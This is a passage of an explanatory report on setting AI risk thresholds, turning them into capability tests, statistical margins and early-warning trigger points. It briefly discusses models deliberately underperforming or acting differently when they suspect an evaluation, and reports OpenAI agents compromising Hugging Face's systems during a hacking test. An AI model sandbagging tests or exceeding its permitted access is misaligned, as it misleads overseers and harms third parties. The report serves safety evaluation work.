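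The calculation also assumes that AI changes only the chance of success, but a helpful model might lead more people to try. Suppose an attempt without AI succeeds 1 time in 10,000. A model that prompts one extra attempt a year adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, even if it gives the attacker no useful help. That is ten times its developer's share, so one extra attempt per decade would be enough to use up the whole share.

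A company could choose the cheapest way to stay within its share. Caputo and colleagues describe such an arrangement, in which companies pick from a menu of safeguards with measured effects. A developer whose model adds four times the permitted risk could install one filter that stops three quarters of the dangerous help, or two independent safeguards that each halve it. In the memo's alternative, a regulator requires particular safeguards whatever they cost, which may be better while nobody can measure the safeguards' effects well.

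A company cannot work out its share of the acceptable risk alone, because it does not know how many other companies share the same limit. If ten developers already account for all the risk society accepts and an eleventh enters the market, the ten have to reduce their risk or the total will exceed the limit. Society would also have to decide how to combine the risks of different kinds of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies mostly assess each risk separately in their frameworks and seldom explain how they would assess the total. A model could therefore stay within its limit for each kind of disaster while its total risk exceeds what society would accept.

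### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

No laboratory test can directly confirm a limit of 5 in 10 million, because even if every trial failed, testers would need about six million of them to be 95% confident that the chance of success was that low.

To avoid this problem, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled because these specify directly how much harm is too much. A company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it can account for its safeguards and the number of people trying to cause harm. They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

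Under the invented budget, if attempts without AI succeed 1 time in 10,000, a model can raise that chance by at most 0.5% of its current value. A model that doubled an attacker's chance would use 200 times its developer's share. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate to know that such a model is far over the limit, so it can set a capability threshold at a level of help well short of doubling. Testers would still have to turn that level of help into a test score.

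Linking the two thresholds also shows when a capability threshold is out of date. If the number of attackers grows tenfold, the same capability becomes roughly ten times as dangerous, but a threshold that refers only to the model would not change. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize companies' current thresholds, arguing that without a link to a particular way of causing harm, it is hard to justify a safeguard or to say how strong it must be.

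Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

Participants in the Oxford meeting recommended numbers where a model of the risk can support them, written scenarios where it can't, and capability tiers where scenarios don't work either. They considered cybersecurity the best candidate for numbers because organisations already report attacks, and AI is likely to cause small harms there before large ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies this risk by modelling it without AI, estimating how AI changes each factor, and combining the factors in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to model because the possible outcomes vary so much. The participants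 also doubted that anyone could ever quantify damage to fundamental rights well.

### Total risk or added risk

A company's model might help an attacker who could get the same help from a rival's model. In that case the company adds almost no risk beyond what already exists, but it is still taking part in something intolerable if the measure is total risk.

One reason to count only added risk is that it shows what a company's decision changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to find, but acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the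 thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Whether a model stays within a limit on added risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each adding 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and the limit on added risk is 2 in 100,000. All ten pass if each is compared with the model before it. If they are compared with the baseline without modern AI, every model from the third onwards fails, and by the tenth the total increase is 1 in 10,000.

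Any increase in risk from an open-weight model is permanent because the developer cannot recall the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if developers keep using existing models as the baseline, and rejects judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's added risk should be at least a tenth of the total, so a small marginal risk is no excuse. One commenter gives a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls only to 96%, so that developer adds 3.2 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but it also shows the danger of relying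 on marginal risk, since each developer can truthfully say that stopping would make little difference because the other two are so reckless.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can make the comparison accurately. A company would have to establish that a rival's model has the dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, some of which the rival may keep secret. It would then have to show that relaxing its own safeguards would not noticeably raise the total, which is unlikely for some harms. For example, if a model gives dangerous health advice, more people are hurt when more people use it, whatever other companies do. A single careless release could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

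A fixed baseline and a cap on the total remove much of the problem. The worked budget limits the risk each developer adds, but it measures that risk against a world without AI and keeps the sum across developers tolerable. It cannot protect anyone from a developer that ignores its share. A company that keeps to the limit while its rivals do not may lose business without making the world much safer. Koessler and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that if companies include the risk they expect from rivals in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

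### Whether the estimates are good enough

Experts disagree widely about how likely the largest risks are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In its survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

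In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, surveyed before it began. The 2023 question did not specify a time period, so the answers are not directly comparable with a yearly limit.

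*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the form of a risk threshold. It reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. Examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards, five were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, around 200 times the tolerance in the worked example. But $100 billion in losses is a much lower bar than a million deaths, and the figures are judgements about AI as a whole, not calculations for a particular system.

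*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. The paper uses both figures as illustrative assumptions in an economic model. They are useful for studying how rules change companies' incentives, but cannot be used to judge whether a real company has met its limit.

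An uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if its whole range lies on one side of the limit. If careful estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the model exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. The estimates for extinction fall on both sides of any plausible limit, so they cannot settle whether the risk is acceptable. The surveyed experts were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, but agreed strongly that it should lead to closer scrutiny (1.49). Using the estimates to prompt closer scrutiny is reasonable for now, provided the companies that make them do not also decide how much scrutiny is enough.

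### Who may decide for the people exposed

Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Developers of frontier models have mostly done both jobs themselves.

Caputo and colleagues argue that public deliberation and governments should settle how much risk is acceptable, and report a consensus at the Oxford meeting that the present division of responsibility is probably not the best one. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. The argument for leaving the choice to companies is largely practical. They know their models best, and a company's limit is better than none where governments haven't set one. But knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people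 should accept, and companies earn money from the risk while others bear most of the harm.

The surveyed experts firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). In 2026, companies proposed larger roles for outsiders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic suggested that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

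A national government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk is acceptable. But a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would spread to other countries, so even an elected government would be choosing a level of risk for people who cannot vote for it.

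## How a risk limit becomes a test that can be passed or failed

The hospital group can test its limit almost directly, because the limit is a miss rate and its engineers can count misses. But a developer of frontier models whose limit is a yearly chance of disaster has to find something it can measure in a laboratory and work out which result would mean the risk had reached the limit.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power. The developer states how much risk it will tolerate and builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI system could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. It then uses the risk model to derive two thresholds, one for a key risk indicator and one for a key control indicator. If the AI system reaches the first threshold, the safeguards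 must meet the second. If they can't, the developer pauses development until they can.

Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional pair of thresholds. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must protect its weights at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The levels come from the US research institute RAND, which designed level 3 to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees from stealing the weights. Campos and colleagues don't derive the 60% and acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The probabilities in the next few paragraphs are invented, but they show how a developer could derive a pair of thresholds from the 1% limit.

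### The path from model to harm

Risk modellers usually split the risk from an attack into three parts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. An attacker usually has to complete several steps, so P is itself a product:

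P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps also completes this one. Suppose criminals make ten serious attempts a year to cripple a large company, and an attempt counts as a success only if it causes at least $500 million in damage.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
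| Write malicious code that works on its systems | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spread to the systems the company depends on | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cause at least $500 million in damage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All four steps | 0.001 | 0.006 |

With ten attempts, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 1% without AI and about 6% if every attacker has the model. The model adds about 5 percentage points, which is five times the tolerance if the tolerance applies to added risk.

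Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. If a fraudulent email and a software flaw would each get them in 30% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%. Multiplying the two chances would give 9%, the chance that both work.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose which paths to model and how finely to divide them into steps. The team's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 combinations, which they cut down by looking at past attacks and dropping implausible cases, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But each extra step excludes routes that nobody thought of, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps,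 so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could actually happen.

The column without AI comes from records of past attacks and from expert review. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch gross errors in a field with many past incidents, but they tested only one reviewer this way.

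### The step that changes most

In the invented example, the model makes an attacker five times as likely to succeed at writing the malicious code, but only 1.2 times as likely to get into the network. The chance of getting into the network starts at one half, so it can at most double. The developer should therefore look for an indicator of how well the model writes attack code.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, and divides each into steps from a standard list of 14 tactics. AI helped most with breaking into systems, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but the amount of help varied widely between attacks. In some of the nine models, most of the added risk came from a higher chance of success, and in others from more attackers or greater damage per attack.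 A developer that tracks only one indicator could therefore miss much of the risk.

Murray and colleagues want an indicator to be relevant to the step, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum. Once models solve nearly every task, the developer has to replace the test, which makes it hard to keep the same standard. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, because these are cheap to repeat on each new model. A trial that compares people working with and without the model gives better evidence about real attackers, but it is expensive and its result applies only to the model tested.

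Good benchmarks don't exist for every step. The nine attack models use only two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws), chosen from a review of more than 20 in cybersecurity. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in email fraud, so the attack models had to rely on the assumption that an AI model good at hacking exercises would be correspondingly good at deception.

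### From a test score to a probability

Someone then has to estimate what a given score implies about a real attack. Murray and colleagues pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to complete the step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Connecting the averages gives a curve from task difficulty to probability, which the developer can use to find the point at which the risk becomes too high.

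The curve's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts followed this process for ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same figure for every task, however difficult. When the researchers had language models stand in for the experts, the models' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. The researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

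The evidence is even thinner for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of model to them and concluded that they could not defend any numerical threshold. A developer can use a risk model to choose which abilities to test even when the model can't support a particular passing score.

### Pairing the score with a safeguard

Suppose the experts agree that a model scoring 60% on Cybench would lead to the figures in the right-hand column of the table. To keep this invented example simple, assume that criminals can use the model for attacks only if they steal its weights, and that if they do, they use it in all ten attempts. If q is the chance that they have the weights in a given year, the added risk is about q × 5%. To keep this below 1%, the developer must keep q below about 20%.

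This pairs a score of 60% with a requirement that security keep the yearly chance of theft under 20%. Nobody can measure that chance directly either, so the developer needs a key control indicator, such as an outside audit confirming that its security meets a given RAND level.

Campos and colleagues point out that fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third. The example shows how:

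| What the developer fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance 1%, score 60% | Chance of theft at most about 20% |
| Tolerance 0.1%, score 60% | Chance of theft at most about 2% |
| Tolerance 1%, chance of theft 50% | Capability threshold at the lower score where experts put the code-writing step at 0.25 |

Campos and colleagues expect the last row to be the usual case for the worst harms, because developers have few safeguards against them and can't easily strengthen those few. In that case, the developer has to limit the model's capabilities.

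Criminals might also cause harm without stealing the model, by getting past the filters on the public service. The developer would therefore need a second control indicator, such as the share of attempts to defeat the filters that succeed, and the combined risk from both routes would have to stay within the 1%. For models capable of causing harm on their own, Campos and colleagues add a third type of indicator, which would measure how strong the evidence is that the model won't do so. When they wrote, in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong guarantees of this kind.

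Companies use a similar two-part structure, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first threshold is a capability, and the second is a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Companies mostly express the second in words. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Forum attributes this partly to AI developers having nothing like the decades of component failures that nuclear engineers can draw on.

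### Why a result must beat the limit by a margin

Test results vary by chance, so a score slightly better than the limit doesn't show that the system itself is better than the limit. For the sepsis model, the hospital group accepts at most 15% missed cases. Suppose its engineers run the model on held-back records of 200 patients who had sepsis, and the model misses 20 of them, or 10%.

The engineers then calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate were above this bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. For 20 misses in 200 cases, the bound is about 14%, which is below the limit, so the model passes. With 5 misses in 50 cases, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the bound would be about 20% and the model would fail. A model with a true miss rate of 15% would miss 10% or fewer of the cases 22% of the time in a test of 50, but only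 about 3% of the time in a test of 200.

The group can turn this rule into a number of permitted misses before it runs the test:

| Sepsis cases in the test | Most misses allowed | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 10% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (6%) | 25% |
| 200 | 21 (10.5%) | 65% |
| 1,000 | 131 (13.1%) | over 99% |

The margin protects patients from a bad model but also rejects some good ones. With 50 cases, the group would have a three in four chance of rejecting a model that comfortably meets its standard. More records would solve this problem, but the group sees only about 200 sepsis cases a year, so collecting 1,000 would take five years or require help from other hospitals. The group could also accept less than 95% confidence, as long as it decides this before the test.

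When a test produces no failures at all, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that misses none of 20 sepsis patients therefore has an upper bound of about 15% on its miss rate (13.9% by exact calculation), which only just meets the limit. By the same rule, testers would need about six million trials to confirm a limit of 5 in 10 million.

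The rule is useful for testing safeguards. To show that fewer than 1% of attempts get past its filters, a developer needs about 300 attempts with no successes. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers. Three hundred versions of the same trick provide much weaker evidence, because a filter that stops one will probably stop them all.

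For a dangerous capability, the developer hopes for a low score, so the upper bound on the score must stay below the threshold. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a 60% threshold is 24 tasks. If the developer treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a model can solve at most 18 (45%) before the upper bound passes 60%. Small tests are almost useless for this purpose. Anterola and colleagues note that two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They base their trigger on a bound of this kind and fix the number of trials beforehand.

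### When a capability score is too low

These bounds account for chance but not for a test that understates what the model can do. With such a test, running more tasks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

A score can be too low because testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model too little time, or left out tools that an attacker would have. A model may also refuse to attempt hacking tasks because its developer trained it to, and a thief with the weights could remove that training. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to aim for an upper estimate of the model's abilities and to put in at least as much effort as potential attackers would, including extra computation while the model runs. They also want testers to allow for improvements after training. Better prompts, new tools and software that lets a model work through long tasks can make an existing model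 more capable.

A harder problem arises if the model performs worse on purpose, or behaves differently when it suspects a test. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) describes a way to look for this. Researchers give a model hazardous and harmless questions, with and without telling it that it is being evaluated. If its accuracy falls only on the hazardous questions, a general loss of ability can't explain the result. But the method can miss a model that recognises tests without being told, because the model might hold back in both conditions and the comparison would show no difference.

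A developer can allow for these errors by acting at a lower score. Suppose it thinks better prompts and tools could add ten percentage points to a Cybench result. It would then require the upper bound to stay below 50% instead of 60%, and the most tasks a model could solve and still pass would fall from 18 to 14, or 35% of the tasks. The developer would also need a margin for growth in the model's abilities before the next test.

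The ten-point allowance is a guess, and a developer under pressure would be tempted to guess low. The developer can improve the guess by giving an older model to a second team with more time and better tools and measuring how much the score rises. An allowance doesn't work if a model deliberately hides an ability, because the gap between its score and its actual ability could be any size. It is therefore safer to treat a model as having reached the threshold whenever testers can't rule out deliberate underperformance.

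### Compute as a first filter

Full testing is expensive, so regulators and developers use training compute to decide which models need it. A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Doubling the number of parameters while using the same data would put it over the threshold.

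The thresholds are rough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the EU figure with the one in Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the US government revoked it in 2025. The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and neither comes from a risk model like the one above.

Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made after training. A model below the threshold stays below it when someone adds tools or lets it run for longer, even if it can now do things that larger models couldn't do a year earlier. Compute is also almost useless for judging the danger of a system with one job. The sepsis model could cause deaths even though it would use a tiny fraction of the compute in the EU threshold.

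A filter of this kind is useful if crossing it leads only to more testing, because a false alarm then does little harm. Models below it still need a check, though it can be simpler. Developers have also found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Campos and colleagues suggest using these before training to predict which thresholds a planned model will reach, so that developers can start building the safeguards. Developers still have to test the model, because the predictions may be wrong.

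Such forecasts matter because scores can rise quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench. Campos and colleagues published their fictional threshold of 60% that same month, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 60% later that year. A developer that had adopted the threshold and its paired security requirement in February would have had well under a year to raise its security to level 3.

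### How well companies define their tests

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, turned the method of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against them. On each criterion, 0% meant that the framework did not mention the matter, 50% that it covered the matter moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard.

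Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Setting tolerances and turning them into indicators was among the weakest areas. OpenAI scored highest in that area, with 28%, and the median was 17%.

| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A defined risk tolerance | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
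| Capability thresholds, at least in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 50% | Google DeepMind 25% |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None higher |
| Reasons to think each pair keeps risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | Six of the 12 at 10% or below |
| Testing that matches what attackers could do | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, five companies 0% |

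Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. OpenAI came closest to a test that a model could clearly pass or fail. It named two generations of its models and set its threshold for self-improving AI at an equally large advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version dropped the figure.

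Differences in wording also make companies' thresholds hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depended on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depended on what the model could do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

Some of the low scores reflect the state of the science. If experts disagree widely about what a test score means for real attacks, a company has good reason to hesitate before publishing a precise link between that score and a probability of disaster. The SaferAI researchers make a similar point, noting that even a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 39% in this area, against 75% for governance, where companies can copy banks and airlines. Immature science is a weaker excuse for the lack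 of numerical limits on safeguards, because developers can already count how often their own testers get past a filter, and they can set a limit on that rate without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

The study has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored published text, so a company with careful private procedures and a short public document would score badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its promises. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. They checked whether a threshold existed but not whether it was set at the right level, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold too high to catch anything dangerous.

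The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20% because it also counted things like safety research. The SaferAI researchers were applying their own organisation's method, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can at least check them.

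Published test reports would show more than published policies, but the reports also have gaps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which none of the companies' model reports met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

SaferAI does not appear to have repeated its scoring since, and its results are partly out of date because the study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute published a broader assessment in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June, and gave no company more than a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The institute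 grades much more than frameworks, so we can't tell from its grades whether companies have become better or worse at turning limits into tests.

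## How alert levels and trigger points give early warning

A developer that waits to act until a test shows a model has reached the limit will usually be too late, because the model may have passed the limit weeks before the test and the safeguards may take months to build. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against biological or advanced cyber risks may need significant resources and lead time. The developer therefore needs an alert level below the limit, and tests frequent enough to show when a model reaches that level.

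### How far below the limit

Call the limit L and the alert level A. Suppose a model scores just under A, so nobody acts. The next test comes t₁ months later, and the score grows by g points a month in the meantime. That test sets off the alert, and engineers then need t₂ months to prepare the safeguards, while the score keeps growing. The test may also understate the model's ability by up to m points, the measurement margin. The safeguards are ready in time if:

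A + m + g(t₁ + t₂) ≤ L

The highest alert level that meets this condition is:

A = L − g(t₁ + t₂) − m

Take the fictional limit of 60% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and suppose that scores grow by 3 points a month, tests are two months apart, safeguards take three months and the margin is 5 points. The alert level is then 60 − 3 × (2 + 3) − 5 = 40. In the worst case, events run like this:

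| Month | What happens | Measured score | Highest likely true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model narrowly misses the alert level | Just under 40 | 45 |
| 2 | The next test sets off the alert, and work on safeguards starts | 46 | 51 |
| 5 | The safeguards are ready | 55 | 60 |

If growth doubles to 6 points a month, the alert level must drop to 25. A developer that left it at 40 would have only two and a half months between the last test below that level and reaching the limit. The safeguards take three months, so even daily testing would not leave enough time.

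The developer could instead shorten one of the delays. At the faster rate, each month saved raises the alert level by 6 points, whether it comes from testing more often or from building safeguards faster. But extra testing can save only so much time, and building safeguards often takes longer than the gap between tests. If the safeguards took a year, the formula would give an alert level of −29. Every possible score would be above that level, so the developer would have to start work at once.

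A 5-point margin is also too small for Cybench, which has only 40 tasks. Random variation alone requires a margin of about 15 points, which puts the alert level at 30 even with the slower growth. Adding the ten-point allowance for better prompts and tools lowers it to 20, about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in February 2025. Scores rose by nearly 6 points a month between that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

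The formula assumes steady growth, but real scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few unsolved tasks remain. A new generation of models can also cause a sudden jump. A careful developer would therefore use the fastest growth it considers plausible over the next t₁ + t₂ months, which may be well above the recent average.

Some abilities are easier to describe by how long they take to double. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets its cyberattack limit at a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If the length of challenge a model can solve doubles every d months, the alert level (before any measurement margin) is:

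A = L / 2<sup>(t₁ + t₂)/d</sup>

With the same five-month delay, the alert level is about 3.4 hours if the doubling time is four months and 1.4 hours if it is two months.

### The comparison with nuclear plants

Nuclear plants use the same reasoning to set automatic shutdowns. US regulations require plants to set these shutdowns to start early enough to correct a problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, pressure in the cooling system may not exceed 2,735 pounds per square inch, and the shutdown for high pressure starts at 2,385.

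The Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.105 explains how to allow for instrument error when choosing such a setting. Engineers start from the analytical limit, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes that the shutdown begins. This limit is far enough below the safety limit to allow for pressure that keeps rising while the signal travels and the control rods drop. Engineers then choose an even lower setting to allow for instrument errors, including any drift since the last calibration. The 1999 edition of the guide accepts an allowance that has a 95% probability of covering 95% of those errors.

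The distance between the safety limit and the analytical limit corresponds to g × t₂ in the AI formula, and the allowance for instrument error corresponds to m. The time between tests is almost zero because the sensors take readings continuously.

Nuclear engineers have much better numbers, though. They can calculate from physics how fast pressure can rise in the accidents they have analysed, and they can check a sensor against a known pressure. Nobody knows how fast a model's abilities can grow, and testers have no model of known ability to check their tests against. An AI developer that borrowed the method would need wider margins to get similar protection.

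A plant's shutdown also happens without people having to meet first. The nearest equivalent in AI is a monitor on a training run. OpenAI published guidelines for such runs in September 2026. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under these guidelines a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But most capability alerts only trigger a human review, so t₂ has to include the review time.

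### What should set off a test

The formula measures the gap between tests in months, but a model can change a great deal in a month when little seems to be happening. Developers therefore also tie tests to events, though each kind of trigger point misses something.

| Trigger point | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow gains from fine-tuning and better prompts | A jump between two dates |
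| Training compute | Larger or more efficient training runs, while they are still under way | Gains made after training |
| Stage of development, such as the end of a run | Each new version, before its release | Harm during the stage itself |
| Wider access | New users, and new ways to alter the model | Changes to the model while access stays the same |
| More computation at the time of use | Abilities that appear only when a model works for longer | Gains from better methods at the same cost |
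| New tools | Abilities that come from combining the model with other software | Tools that outsiders build |

A trigger based on training compute normally uses effective compute, because raw compute doesn't reflect improvements in method. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, each operation counts double. A run with three times as many operations as the last one, using methods twice as efficient, therefore has six times the effective compute. The efficiency gain has to be estimated, and an underestimate delays the test.

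Companies first chose different testing intervals. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for testing at least once per twofold increase, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic chose a fourfold interval in 2023, though it has since changed its schedule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning.

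A longer interval between tests can be safe if the alert level is set low enough. If each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points to the score, a model can gain 5 points between tests at twofold intervals, 10 at fourfold and about 13 at sixfold. At this slower rate, and with the other figures from the Cybench example, the alert levels would be 41, 36 and 33. Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests to cover the gap between rounds.

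Tests tied to a stage of development are the most common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the usual times as before deployment, during training and after deployment. Caputo and colleagues would start even earlier, classifying a model before its main training based on an estimate of its capabilities. Early classification matters when a new generation is much more capable than the last. If the current model scores 39% and the next one gains 25 points, a developer that tests only finished models will get no alert until the new model is past the limit.

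A check just before release can also come too late, because a model can cause harm before it leaves the company. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour.

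The same weights can become more dangerous when other people gain access to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a new assessment if a change, such as releasing the weights or letting users fine-tune the model, means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later public release then needs its own trigger.

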